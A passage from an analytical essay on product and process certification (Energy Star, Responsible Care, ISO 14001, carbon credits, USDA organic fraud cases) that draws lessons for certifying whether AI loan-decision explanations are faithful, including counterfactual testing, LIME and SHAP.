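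The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after learning that the laboratory that had supposedly tested it had never seen it, and they rejected a light bulb for similar reasons. For the air cleaner, the investigators left blank the space for a safety laboratory's file number, and officials accepted their word that the product met the standard. Officials never responded about the fourth product, a string of lights submitted with results from an invented laboratory. The third-party requirement therefore stopped false claims only when officials contacted the third party.

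GAO's test shows how easily a fraud could have entered the Energy Star program. It does not show how many real Energy Star products were failing at the time, and GAO had not picked its 20 products at random. The investigators also did not test what happened after a product reached the shops, where officials relied on spot checks and on manufacturers testing one another's goods. Competitors did sometimes catch each other. After rivals complained about its testing methods, LG had to take the label off some of its refrigerators in January 2010, but people who had bought one before the complaints had already paid for the electricity it used.

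### What changed afterwards

GAO reported in a 2011 follow-up that new rules had taken effect on 1 January that year. Manufacturers could no longer vouch for their own figures. A recognised laboratory now has to test the product and an independent certification body has to approve the results before the label goes on, according to *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the label. There are more than 500 such laboratories and over 20 certification bodies.

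The certification bodies also test products that are already on sale. According to EPA, they test between 5% and 20% of models a year, depending on the category, and the brand owners pay. The agency may nominate up to half of the models tested, and the rest are drawn at random. A manufacturer whose product fails can dispute the result. If the dispute fails, EPA disqualifies the product and publishes its name. The agency then searches online shops for disqualified products that still carry the logo.

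If certifiers tested a random tenth of models each year and caught every failure, the chance of discovering a false claim would be 10% in one year and 27% over three years on the market. In the earlier example with a fine of €500,000, a 10% chance was just enough to keep an honest vendor from making false claims, and a 27% chance would also have deterred a vendor who could not meet the criteria.

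In 2023, certifiers tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, which EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports as a compliance rate of 94%. That is a good result for a label once awarded to a petrol-driven clock, but the rate is only approximate because some of the 74 had failed in an earlier year's tests. The problem is clearest for lamps, where 21 were tested and 18 disqualified, which does not mean that six in seven were bad. If EPA nominates models it has reason to doubt, the tested sample would also look worse than the whole market.

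Lighting products made up 45 of the 74 disqualifications, and EPA has put bulb makers with high failure rates under closer watch. It can do so only because it tests enough products to see which manufacturers keep failing.

We cannot compare the 94% with a figure from before 2011, because GAO tested the officials with imaginary goods, while the certifiers tested real ones. But each of the tricks the investigators used would now have to get past laboratory testing.

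### Companies that choose to join

Many schemes cover a whole company, and researchers usually judge them by comparing members with non-members. This comparison can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If clean companies join because it is easy for them, members will look better than non-members even when the scheme does nothing. If dirty companies join to repair their reputations, a useful scheme can look harmful.

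The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has had the most scrutiny of this kind. The industry's US trade association started it in 1989 because the public had a poor opinion of chemical companies. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but at first the programme did not require outside audits or set explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined whether peer pressure is enough to make members of a voluntary programme cut pollution. It compared how fast companies improved, using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government whether or not they belong to a programme. Comparing improvement removes part of the self-selection problem, since a member that started out dirtier can still improve faster. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article in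 the student newspaper Duke Chronicle, Lenox described the findings, which covered about 1,500 companies. Emissions were falling across the industry, but more slowly among members than non-members. Some companies had evidently joined for the reputation and left the cleanup to others. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways that would have slowed their progress anyway, such as running older plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, did more to address this. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the part of a decision caused by something unrelated to the outcome. In this case, they used information about a company's other plants. A plant in Ohio may end up in Responsible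 Care because its owner is under pressure over a plant in Texas, and that pressure should affect emissions in Ohio only through membership. They estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar non-member plants. This assumption about Ohio is the weak point, since a head office under pressure may change its policy everywhere at once. But that would normally make members cleaner, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

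The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut accidents by roughly 70%. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company itself and attracts wide attention, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members may have followed the parts of the code they already had reason to follow.

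Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that economists disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Some studies find them quite effective, some find them ineffective, and others, including the two studies of Responsible Care's effect on pollution, find them counter-productive.

The industry answered Lenox by pointing out that the programme had changed. Yosie, speaking for the industry in 2002, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every member needed independent certification from 2005. King also came to a more favourable view, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems and that these were reducing toxic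 waste. He relied on an article published in 2005, which is too early to show what compulsory certification achieved.

King also reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical firms' share prices by calming public fears. Given the emissions data, investors seem to have rewarded the industry for a promise about pollution that members, on the whole, were not keeping.

### Audits of paperwork: ISO 14001

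Cihon and colleagues based some of their optimism on ISO 14001, which requires an outside audit. The auditor checks that a company has set environmental goals, assigned responsibility and kept records. The standard sets no limit on emissions, so a factory that pollutes heavily can pass if it has a good management system.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. To address self-selection, they controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and modelled the decision to seek certification together with its effect. They called the programme's sword weak because auditors check members but the results stay private and sanctions are mild. The improvement is therefore a little surprising, and suggests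 that regular outside audits can help even when auditors have little power.

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, looked inside nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of their adoption of the standard was ceremonial. Organisations produced the documents that auditors wanted to see, but daily work often carried on with little regard to them.

The two findings are compatible. Thousands of facilities can improve on average even if some only appear to follow the standard, and nine case studies cannot show how common those are. But buyers see the same certificate on both kinds of factory. ISO/IEC 42001, which follows the same pattern, could hide the same difference between AI vendors.

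### Carbon credits with the paperwork in order

A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. The certifying bodies publish detailed rules, and independent auditors check each project against them. On paper, the market therefore has most of the safeguards that Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

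It is hard to know what would have happened without the project. A developer might protect a forest and forecast that it would otherwise have lost 1,000 hectares. If it loses 400, the developer earns credits for 600. But if similar unprotected forests nearby lost only 450, the project saved 50 hectares. More than nine-tenths of the credits would then be worthless, even if everyone had followed the rules.

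In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap at 26 project sites in six countries. They compared deforestation at each site after the project began with deforestation in a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation had closely followed the site's. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than their developers claimed. For the 18 projects with enough information, West and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of the expected credits represented real reductions.

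Verra, whose standard the projects used, objected when newspapers reported an earlier version of this research. It argued that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road beside a particular forest, and so badly misjudge what a project achieves. This objection is fair for any single site but less convincing for the whole pattern, because random mismatches should make some projects look better than they are. It would explain a general shortfall only if developers had consistently chosen forests in more danger than the forests' history suggested. In November 2023 Verra published a new method that bases the forecast on deforestation across a whole region and no longer lets developers make the forecast themselves.

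Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions. The share was highest, at 68%, for projects that destroyed HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, and was 25% for projects to avoid deforestation. Wind farms had no statistically significant effect, mainly because investors would have built many of them anyway.

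Credits can fail even where a meter can measure the result. Projects that destroyed SF6, another industrial gas that a factory can meter, reached only 16%. When a factory earns money for each tonne it destroys, it has a reason to produce more of the gas first. This is an unusually pure case of means-ends decoupling, and reading the meter more carefully would not have prevented it.

### From refrigerators to software

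These schemes differ in how much of the evidence the applicant controlled. GAO's investigators got labels by supplying the numbers themselves, but failed when an official checked with a laboratory. Responsible Care members originally vouched for their own conduct. Forest developers faced auditors but wrote the forecast that determined how many credits they would earn. Manufacturers still pay for Energy Star testing, but they no longer run the tests or, for products on sale, choose the samples. IEEE CertifAIEd looks more like the older schemes because the vendor writes the "Case for Ethics".

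ISO 14001 only partly fits this pattern, because its auditors depend heavily on what a company shows them, yet emissions still fell. The schemes also differ in other ways, including how easy the quality is to measure and whether a government backs the label. Isolating the effect of one rule would require assigning it at random, as economists did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Energy Star also succeeds because energy use can be measured reliably. Two laboratories that test the same refrigerator should get nearly the same number of kilowatt-hours. Assessors have no comparable agreed test for whether loan software gives its real reasons, so a programme could copy all of Energy Star's procedures and still certify unfaithful explanations. Off-the-shelf purchases are also harder with software. An inspector can buy a refrigerator from a shop anonymously, but a vendor that runs loan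 software on its own servers could give the assessor one model and the bank another.

Comparing members of an AI labelling scheme with non-members is even less feasible. King and Lenox could make such a comparison because US law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined a scheme. No comparable record exists of how faithful AI explanations are, for members or non-members. Researchers could find that holders of an AI certificate have better policies, as ISO 14001 holders do, without learning whether their products' explanations are any more faithful.

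The covert test is much easier to adapt to AI transparency labels. Researchers could build loan software that rejects people because of their postcode but displays "short credit history" as the reason, then submit it for every seal on the market. They would know which explanations were false because they had written them. A few dozen such submissions would give a first estimate of how often certifiers catch a false claim, and adding some honest products would show how often they reject a true one.

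## Organic certification: fraud, disputed standards and repair

No laboratory test can establish that an ear of corn is organic. Tests can detect genetic modification and some pesticides before they wash off, but a farmer who sprays non-GM corn at the right time can still harvest grain that passes both. Certifiers must therefore work out what happened in a field months earlier, mostly from records the farmer keeps. Certifying that loan software gives its real reasons is more like this work than like Energy Star's product testing.

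### From private schemes to a legal definition

American organic labels began as voluntary private schemes. Growers founded one of the best known, California Certified Organic Farmers, in 1973. Other groups and some states wrote their own rules, so "organic" meant different things in different places. In 1990 Congress told the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a single national standard. USDA's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge. It drew more than 275,000 public comments, and the final rules, in force since October 2002, prohibit all three.

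Farms still choose whether to seek certification, but the law now restricts use of the word "organic." With a few exceptions, a business needs a certificate to sell food as organic, and USDA can act against a business that lacks one. Sales of organic products grew from $3.4 billion in 1997 to more than $63 billion in 2021, according to the introduction to the rule that later tightened the system (USDA, 2023).

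### How a farm gets and keeps the seal

The standard regulates farming methods rather than the properties of the harvested product. The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) summarises it as a ban on biotechnology, antibiotics, growth hormones and many synthetic chemicals. A field must go three years without prohibited substances before its crops qualify as organic.

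The farmer writes a plan for meeting these rules, then hires and pays a certifier to check it. USDA accredits the certifiers, which may be private companies or public agencies. In July 2023, 75 certifiers covered more than 45,000 farms and businesses worldwide, according to *National Organic Program* (2023), a report by USDA's Office of Inspector General. The certifier inspects the farm before issuing the first certificate and at least once every calendar year afterwards, usually by appointment.

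Certifiers also test for chemical residues. Congress asked for periodic testing in 1990, but USDA did not issue a detailed rule until 2012. Certifiers must now take samples from at least 5% of the operations they certify each year.

A certifier that finds a violation notifies the farm and sets a deadline for correcting or disputing it. If the farm does neither, the certifier can suspend or revoke its certificate. The farm can appeal to USDA, which generally takes up to six months, and keeps its certificate in the meantime. Once a suspension takes effect, the certifier has three working days to record it in a public database that buyers can search. USDA can also fine violators, by up to $22,392 per violation in 2024, and suspend careless certifiers.

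### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, sold at least $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, much of it through an Iowa brokerage. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019) that more than 90% of the 11.5 million bushels was falsely marketed as organic. Constant bought non-organic grain from other growers, sprayed certified fields with forbidden chemicals, and mixed organic grain with non-organic grain. Most of what he sold became feed for chickens and cattle whose meat was sold as organic. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States.

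He did have certified fields, and Quality Assurance International, a certifier, approved his operation for more than a decade. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) calls his method "salting," in which the inspector sees a small, active organic farm and the owner later mixes its crop with a much larger amount of ordinary grain. One of his inspectors, Maryann Kohl, told the Kansas City Star that as far as she could tell he was doing everything right, which may have been true of the fields she saw.

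The other checks also failed to stop Constant. *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (Associated Press, 2020), which carries the Star's investigation, cites a 2010 audit that found no residue testing by four certifiers responsible for 5,000 operations. *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office) reports that in 2015 an associate of Constant's, who had no connection with the land in question, signed a form stating that nobody had used chemicals on it for three years. Constant also signed the form, which was part of an application to certify those fields.

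USDA had also received a warning. In 2007 a soybean processor tested a railcar of Constant's "organic" beans and found genetically modified material, as much as 20% in one sample. The processor lost $100,000 on the shipment. Its certifier complained to USDA, but the processor's owner never heard from the department, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. Constant's later grain was not genetically modified, so the same test would not have found a problem with it.

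A competitor finally exposed Constant after noticing that he was selling too much grain too cheaply. Anyone who had his total sales and acreage could have worked out that he did not control enough organic land to grow what he sold. But each inspector saw only one farm's version of its records, and each buyer saw only its own purchases. The certifier's parent company said that Constant went to great lengths to deceive inspectors, but neither the company nor the government would tell the Star how he did it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good an inspection would have had to be to catch the fraud.

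A judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison. Shoppers had paid extra for organic farming that had not taken place, yet his lawyer had argued that the fraud harmed nobody. A lawyer for one of his suppliers pointed out that everyone along the chain had resold the grain and that shoppers had enjoyed their meals.

### Soybeans that became organic at sea

The other major case exposed in 2017 involved imports. In 2016 a ship carried about 36 million pounds of soybeans from Turkey to California. The soybeans had started in Ukraine as non-organic beans, and the organic label added about $4 million to their value, according to the Washington Post story quoted in SEJ's *Massive Imports Of Corn And Soybeans Belie "Organic" Label* (2017).

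USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017), a letter to the Turkish exporter Beyaz Agro, describes how a cargo of soybeans from Ukraine came to be certified as organic. Before the beans left Ukraine, someone had fumigated them with aluminium phosphide, which organic rules forbid. Beyaz Agro then asked an accredited certifier, Kiwa-BCS, for certificates covering the cargo. Beyaz Agro supplied papers describing organic soybeans from Russia and left out every document that mentioned Ukraine. Three days later Kiwa-BCS issued three genuine certificates, which were wrong because Beyaz Agro had chosen what evidence the certifier saw.

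Investigators traced the beans through plant-health certificates, which governments issue to stop pests crossing borders. The certificates therefore recorded both the Ukrainian origin and the fumigation, and the Turkish certificates referred to the Ukrainian ones. The importer in Virginia also held copies of the invoices with "non-GMO" where the certifier's copies had "organic". By the time USDA discovered the fraud, about 21 million pounds had gone to customers, mainly as animal feed.

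American farmers had been suspicious for some time. Imports of organic corn from Turkey had risen from 15,000 tonnes in 2014 to 399,000 in 2016, according to DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017). In slides on the organic grain trade, Golbitz listed the questions this raised, including whether some countries were exporting more organic grain than they grew. John Bobbe, who ran a marketing co-operative for organic grain farmers, gave USDA the names of suspicious ships in September 2016. He told Modern Farmer's *Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap* (2018) that officials had said it was too late to investigate, and that he believed they acted only because of the Post. But USDA proposed revoking Beyaz Agro's certificate on 28 April 2017, two weeks before the story appeared, although a Post reporter had by then been asking questions for at least two months.

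The threatened fine was $11,000 per violation. Under the earlier formula, a single fine of that size would deter a seller who cannot meet the criteria from using a label worth $4 million only if the chance of being caught were at least 99.7%. Doubling the fine would barely lower that threshold. Constant's prison term and the order to forfeit $128 million were far greater deterrents, but both require prosecutors to prove a crime.

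The imports also hurt honest farmers in a way that Akerlof's model of second-hand cars leaves out. Buyers still trusted the label, but the extra "organic" supply pushed down the price. Organic corn fell from $14 to $7.50 a bushel, less than most American growers' costs. Bobbe's co-operative put the losses from imports at $300 million to $400 million over three years. The co-operative is an interested party, and its figure includes competition from honest imports as well as fraud. Ordinary grain was also getting cheaper in those years.

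### The rule of 2023

USDA began tightening its controls before it changed the rules. In 2018 and 2019 it compared what farms around the Black Sea claimed to harvest with what their land could yield, and investigated suspicious suppliers. At least 180 operations there, 60% of the total, lost their certificates. The region's share of American spending on imported organic grain and oilseeds had already fallen from 49% in 2016 to 21% in 2018.

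The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which USDA published in January 2023 and implemented in March 2024, extended such checks to the whole system. Honest sellers had a price premium to protect, and the organic industry had lobbied for more regulation. An industry representative admitted to Pfankuch, a reporter in South Dakota, that this was unusual in agriculture.

Traders, brokers and importers who never touched the grain often needed no certificate, but most must now be certified. USDA describes a $71 million case in South Dakota in which the people behind a business lost their organic certificates, then set up new brokerages and kept operating. Exemptions remain for shops that do no processing, hauliers, farms with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less, and firms that handle only sealed packages.

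**Import certificates.** Every organic shipment into the United States now needs an electronic certificate giving its origin and weight. The exporter's certifier creates the certificate in USDA's database, and the importer enters its details in the customs system. USDA can then compare the two records to look for invented certificate numbers, shipments that exceed the certified weight, or exporters who have lost their certification.

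Certifiers must make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of the operations they certify each year. They may give up to four hours' notice where access or safety requires it, and may inspect only part of the operation. USDA chose 5% because most certifiers were already inspecting that many, so the requirement changed little for them. If certifiers chose operations at random at that rate, each would get a surprise visit once every 20 years on average, although certifiers can visit risky operations more often.

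At every annual inspection, the certifier must do a trace-back audit, which traces products to the previous certified business, and a mass-balance audit, which checks that the quantities going in match the quantities coming out. When the certifier sees signs of risk, it must follow a product further along the supply chain. Certifiers must also share information relevant to a suspected violation.

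The import certificate might not have stopped the Ukrainian soybeans. Kiwa-BCS could have entered the same false Russian origin in a database, and the weight would have matched. The rule addresses this by requiring certifiers to have a documented system for confirming that shipments are authentic. How well that works depends on whether certifiers look for evidence that the exporter did not select.

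The changes also created a backlog. The Congressional Research Service reports that some newly covered businesses had to wait for certification and that USDA struggled with the large number of import certificates. The department also had trouble tracing some goods that passed through countries whose organic rules it accepts as equivalent to its own.

### How a mass balance exposes a fraud

A farm with 500 certified acres of corn, yielding about 120 bushels an acre, can grow about 60,000 bushels a year. Its owner could secretly buy 90,000 bushels of ordinary corn and sell 150,000 bushels as organic. An inspector would compare the total organic corn that came in with the corn that went out or stayed in storage.

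| Bushels of corn | Records left as they are | Owner inflates the harvest | Owner hides some sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| In store at the start | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Recorded harvest | 60,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| Total in | 65,000 | 155,000 | 65,000 |
| Recorded organic sales | 150,000 | 150,000 | 60,000 |
| In store at the end | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total out | 155,000 | 155,000 | 65,000 |
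| Unexplained corn | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded yield per acre | 120 | 300 | 120 |

If the owner leaves the records alone, 90,000 bushels have no recorded source. Inflating the recorded harvest makes the totals agree, but then the farm appears to grow 300 bushels an acre, far more than its land can produce. Catching this requires a yield analysis, which compares that figure with what the land should produce. USDA recommends yield analyses and warns that a mass balance does not replace them, but the 2023 rule requires only the mass balance at annual inspections.

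Hiding sales defeats both calculations because it makes the farm's own books consistent and plausible, but the buyers still have records of what they bought. Suppose three feed mills each bought 50,000 bushels. A certifier tracing one mill's corn back to the farm would see nothing odd, since the farm can grow 60,000. Only someone who combined the records of all three mills would find the total of 150,000, so sharing information matters as much as the arithmetic. Constant's competitor did a rough version of this by watching the market.

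Small frauds are harder to find. If the owner adds 6,000 bushels of non-organic corn and records a yield of 132 bushels an acre, that figure looks like the result of a good year.

### What the enforcement figures count

USDA received 755 complaints in 2025, according to an edition of *Organic Insider*, its newsletter on the organic programme. The same edition also reports that officials refused entry to two shipments of pea protein, totalling more than 21 tons, at the port of Long Beach, California. One carried the organic seal but had neither a valid import certificate nor a certified importer, and the other tested positive for a prohibited substance. The exporter lost its certification.

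Another edition of USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) reports that irregularities in import data led to investigations of two importers of Chinese products. Both had sold goods as organic without the required certificates. One, which dealt in plant extracts and juices, could not show that its products were organic. The investigation spread to its supplier, whose certificate was then suspended. The other importer, which dealt in frozen vegetables, re-exported the offending goods.

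These cases show that the new data can lead investigators to violations before anyone complains, but not how common fraud is. USDA received 732 complaints in 2023. Of the cases still open at the end of that year, 69% concerned businesses making organic claims without a certificate, and only 12% concerned fraud. Of the cases closed that year, 14% involved no violation. Dividing complaints by certified operations (755 by roughly 47,500, or 1.6%) would be meaningless, because most of the businesses complained about are probably not certified.

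Complaints also depend on somebody noticing, so a successful fraud produces none while it lasts. NPR's *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014) reported about 200 complaints a year, and the number has since more than tripled. The increase could reflect more cheating, a larger market, or greater confidence that USDA will act. Cases also differ greatly in size. One 2025 case ended with the destruction of 191 cartons of raspberries, after a Mexican grower failed to clean a sprayer properly between onion fields and organic ones. Constant's fraud, at its height, involved one in every 14 bushels of the organic corn crop.

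In 2021, USDA stopped accepting certifiers accredited by the Indian government and required Indian operations to apply to certifiers it had accredited itself. The number of certified operations in India fell from 4,023 to 1,471. USDA suggests that the drop may indicate how much cheating and mishandling had been going on. Those problems probably explain some of the drop, but small farms may also have left because of the cost or the paperwork.

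To estimate how common organic fraud is, inspectors would need to choose operations at random and examine them thoroughly enough to find hidden sales. Certifiers may choose operations for surprise inspections at random, by risk or after a complaint, so a combined failure rate would mix very different groups. At the time of the inspector general's 2023 review, USDA was still drafting measures of whether its new rule worked.

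### Keeping the rules and losing the aims

Organic certification also faces the criticism that its seal does not directly guarantee the small farms, varied crops and healthy soil that many of the movement's founders wanted. Auditing grain cannot resolve this criticism. In *Paradise Sold*, Shapin (2006) asked what people are buying when they buy organic, and described how Whole Foods grew from a single countercultural vegetarian shop in Austin, Texas, into a company with annual revenue of more than $5 billion.

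In *Agrarian Dreams* (2004), a study of organic growers in California, the geographer Julie Guthman found that many farmed much like their conventional neighbours, growing a few valuable crops with hired labour and replacing forbidden sprays with permitted ones. She partly blamed the rules, which define organic farming largely by lists of allowed and prohibited substances. The price premium also attracted large growers and helped to raise land prices, which put pressure on everyone to farm more intensively. This is means-ends decoupling, since the growers she described could pass every inspection. Her evidence is mainly interviews and observation. The pattern may be weaker outside California, which has unusually expensive land and powerful vegetable growers.

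The same complaint led to a legal dispute over hydroponics. Hydroponic growers raise tomatoes, berries or lettuce without soil, feeding the roots with dissolved nutrients. The 1990 law requires an organic crop plan to foster soil fertility. In 2010 the National Organic Standards Board, a volunteer panel that advises USDA, recommended against certifying hydroponic farms. USDA did not adopt the recommendation, and some certifiers accepted these farms while others refused. In 2017 the board rejected a ban by eight votes to seven. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, and several farms that grow in soil sued USDA. A federal court ruled for the department in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2022, accepting that the soil requirements apply only to farms that use soil.

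Dissatisfied farmers had meanwhile founded the Real Organic Project, which gives an additional label to certified farms that grow in soil. Shoppers who know about the label can look for it, but others cannot tell from the organic seal alone whether a tomato was grown in a field or in a bag of coconut fibre.

Whether certifying hydroponic produce has made the organic seal lose its meaning depends on what the seal was supposed to mean. A certified hydroponic tomato suits a buyer who wants to avoid synthetic pesticides, but not one who is paying to improve farmland. The AI label "explainable" similarly means different things to loan applicants and engineers.

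Defenders of the seal can reply that a clear rule about process is worth having even if it covers only part of the organic ideal. The 1990 law was meant to assure consumers that organic products "meet a consistent standard", and it contained no promise to reform farming. Inspectors can usually tell whether a farmer may use a particular spray. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a farm is in harmony with nature, and sellers would exploit the vagueness, as they do with the word "natural". Even a farm that only swaps one spray for another has stopped using most synthetic pesticides.

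I​n my view this reply succeeds against the claim that the seal is empty, but not against the claim that it misleads.

 Buyers pay the premium partly for aims that the rules leave out, and pictures of pasture on the packaging encourage them to.

Eggs show both the problem and a way to repair it. Organic rules required outdoor access for poultry, but in 2002 USDA overruled a Massachusetts certifier that had refused to count a roofed porch as the outdoors. Large producers could then keep their hens on screened porches and still use the seal. In November 2023 USDA published a rule under which enclosed porches no longer count as outdoor space, and it gave existing egg producers until 2029 to comply. The correction took two decades and was possible only because a single body, USDA, could rewrite the standard for everyone.

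### Which parts have a counterpart in AI

Some of the system, such as rules for certifiers and yearly audits, already exists. A public database of current and suspended certificates would be easy to copy and would let the bank manager check a seal in a minute.

The law doesn't control the terms used in AI labels the way it controls the word "organic". A company that calls its corn organic without a certificate is breaking a specific rule, and such claims make up most of USDA's open cases. A vendor can call loan software explainable without anyone's permission, and can keep using the word even if a certifier withdraws its seal.

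Mass balance has a partial counterpart in AI, because a model leaves records when it runs. If banks received 150,000 loan scores in a year and the certified model produced only 60,000, some other model produced the rest. An assessor could also compare digital fingerprints of the certified model and the model in use. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A dishonest vendor might keep a second set of logs, as a farmer might keep a second set of books, so the assessor would want records the vendor did not write, such as the banks' own counts or a cloud company's bills. Like the Ukrainian plant-health certificates, these records exist for another purpose, which makes them harder for a vendor to falsify in advance.

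Trace-back would matter when a vendor builds on another company's model. If the supplier changes that model, the vendor's certificate may no longer be accurate, even though the vendor has changed nothing. Organic inspectors trace corn back to the previous certified business, but an AI assessor may find that the supplier has no certificate and will not answer questions.

These checks can show that the bank is using the model the assessor examined, but not that its explanations are faithful, because explanations, unlike crops, cannot be weighed and compared with the acreage available to produce them. A vendor can print a plausible reason beside each of 150,000 decisions at almost no cost, and a competitor would see nothing suspicious in the volume or the price. The closest organic equivalent to a test of faithfulness is the residue test, which looks for evidence in the product itself and can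 miss a violation when the inspector samples at the wrong time.

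## Laboratory tests of whether AI explanations are true to the model

A crop fails a residue test when the laboratory finds a forbidden pesticide in it. The word "explainable" can't mean much on a label unless an AI system can fail a test for it just as clearly. Every vendor can print a reason beside each refusal, so the test must require more than that.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the bank's software approves anyone who scores above 520. It gives one applicant 510 and prints "short credit history" as the reason for rejection. An assessor resubmits the application, changing only the postcode. The score rises to 525, and the software approves the loan. Changing the postcode was enough to reverse the decision, but the printed reason didn't mention it.

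The assessor can discover this without understanding the network. The test only requires permission to run the software many times on invented applications, though auditors do not always get that permission.

The printed reason may still be partly true. If the assessor restores the old postcode, lengthens the credit history and gets 525 again, then each fact lowered the score by 15 points and the software reported only one of them. It would then be accurate to label the software as giving "a reason for every refusal", but false to label it as giving every fact that could have reversed the refusal. The certifier has to choose between those claims before testing starts and specify how many points make a fact worth reporting.

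Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause altogether. The table shows three possible rules. Each gives this applicant 510 and would give 540 to someone with a long credit history and a different postcode.

| Rule inside the software | Score after changing only the postcode | Score after changing only the credit history | Score after changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 15 points for the postcode and 15 for the short history | 525 | 525 | 540 |
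| Deduct 30 points only if both apply | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Deduct 30 points if either applies | 510 | 510 | 540 |

Under the "either" rule, a new postcode leaves the score at 510, so an assessor who stopped there would conclude that the postcode did not matter. But the same postcode would lower the score of an applicant with a long credit history by 30 points. Changing two facts at a time reveals the rule. Software with 20 inputs has only 190 pairs to test, but software with several hundred inputs has more combinations than any computer could test. A rule that depends on six facts together could therefore be missed.

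The neighbourhood can also affect the score indirectly. If the software's inputs include the branch that received the application, it may not use the postcode. Changing the postcode would then not change the score, and an explanation that omitted it would be correct, but people from a poor district would still lose points. This test shows which inputs the software uses, but not what those inputs stand in for.

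### What LIME and SHAP estimate

Vendors of opaque models often explain them using feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. In *Position*, a conference paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 24 of them had used feature attribution.

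Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, in 2016. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. It then finds the simple weighted sum that best reproduces the model's scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. If the sum contains "minus 15 for this postcode", the explanation lists the postcode as a reason. LIME therefore describes a simple imitation of the model, fitted to a small region around the application. The imitation may be poor if the model's behaviour changes abruptly within that region, and the explanation depends on how large the region is.

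SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses an idea from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. It starts from a reference score and adds the applicant's facts one by one, recording how much each changes the score. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For an input i, the contribution is the average of

(score with i and the facts added before it) − (score with only the facts added before it)

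Twenty inputs can be added in more than two billion billion orders, so the software usually estimates the average or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. The contributions always sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

If 540 is the reference score in the table above, then under the "either" rule, adding the short history first lowers the score by 30 points and adding the postcode afterwards has no effect. In the opposite order, the postcode lowers the score by 30 points and the history has no effect, so the average is 15 points each. The "both" rule and the rule with separate deductions also give 15 points each. SHAP would therefore give the same explanation for all three programs, although a different postcode would raise the applicant's score by 15 points under separate deductions, 30 under the "both" rule and none under the "either" rule.

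SHAP correctly calculates the fact's fair share of the responsibility here. Readers go wrong when they take that share as a prediction of what would happen if the fact changed, which is what an applicant wants to know. In a law review article, *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) complain that such explanations appear to guide people's actions but often cannot.

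Vendors can also deliberately make an explanation look better than the model behind it.

### Why several explanations can fit one network

Even an interpretable model can have more than one correct explanation. The simple scorecard subtracts 60 points for each missed payment, so an applicant with one missed payment loses 60 points compared with someone who has missed none. If applicants have missed half a payment on average, the same applicant loses only 30 points compared with the average. A vendor could honestly report either number as the effect of the missed payment.

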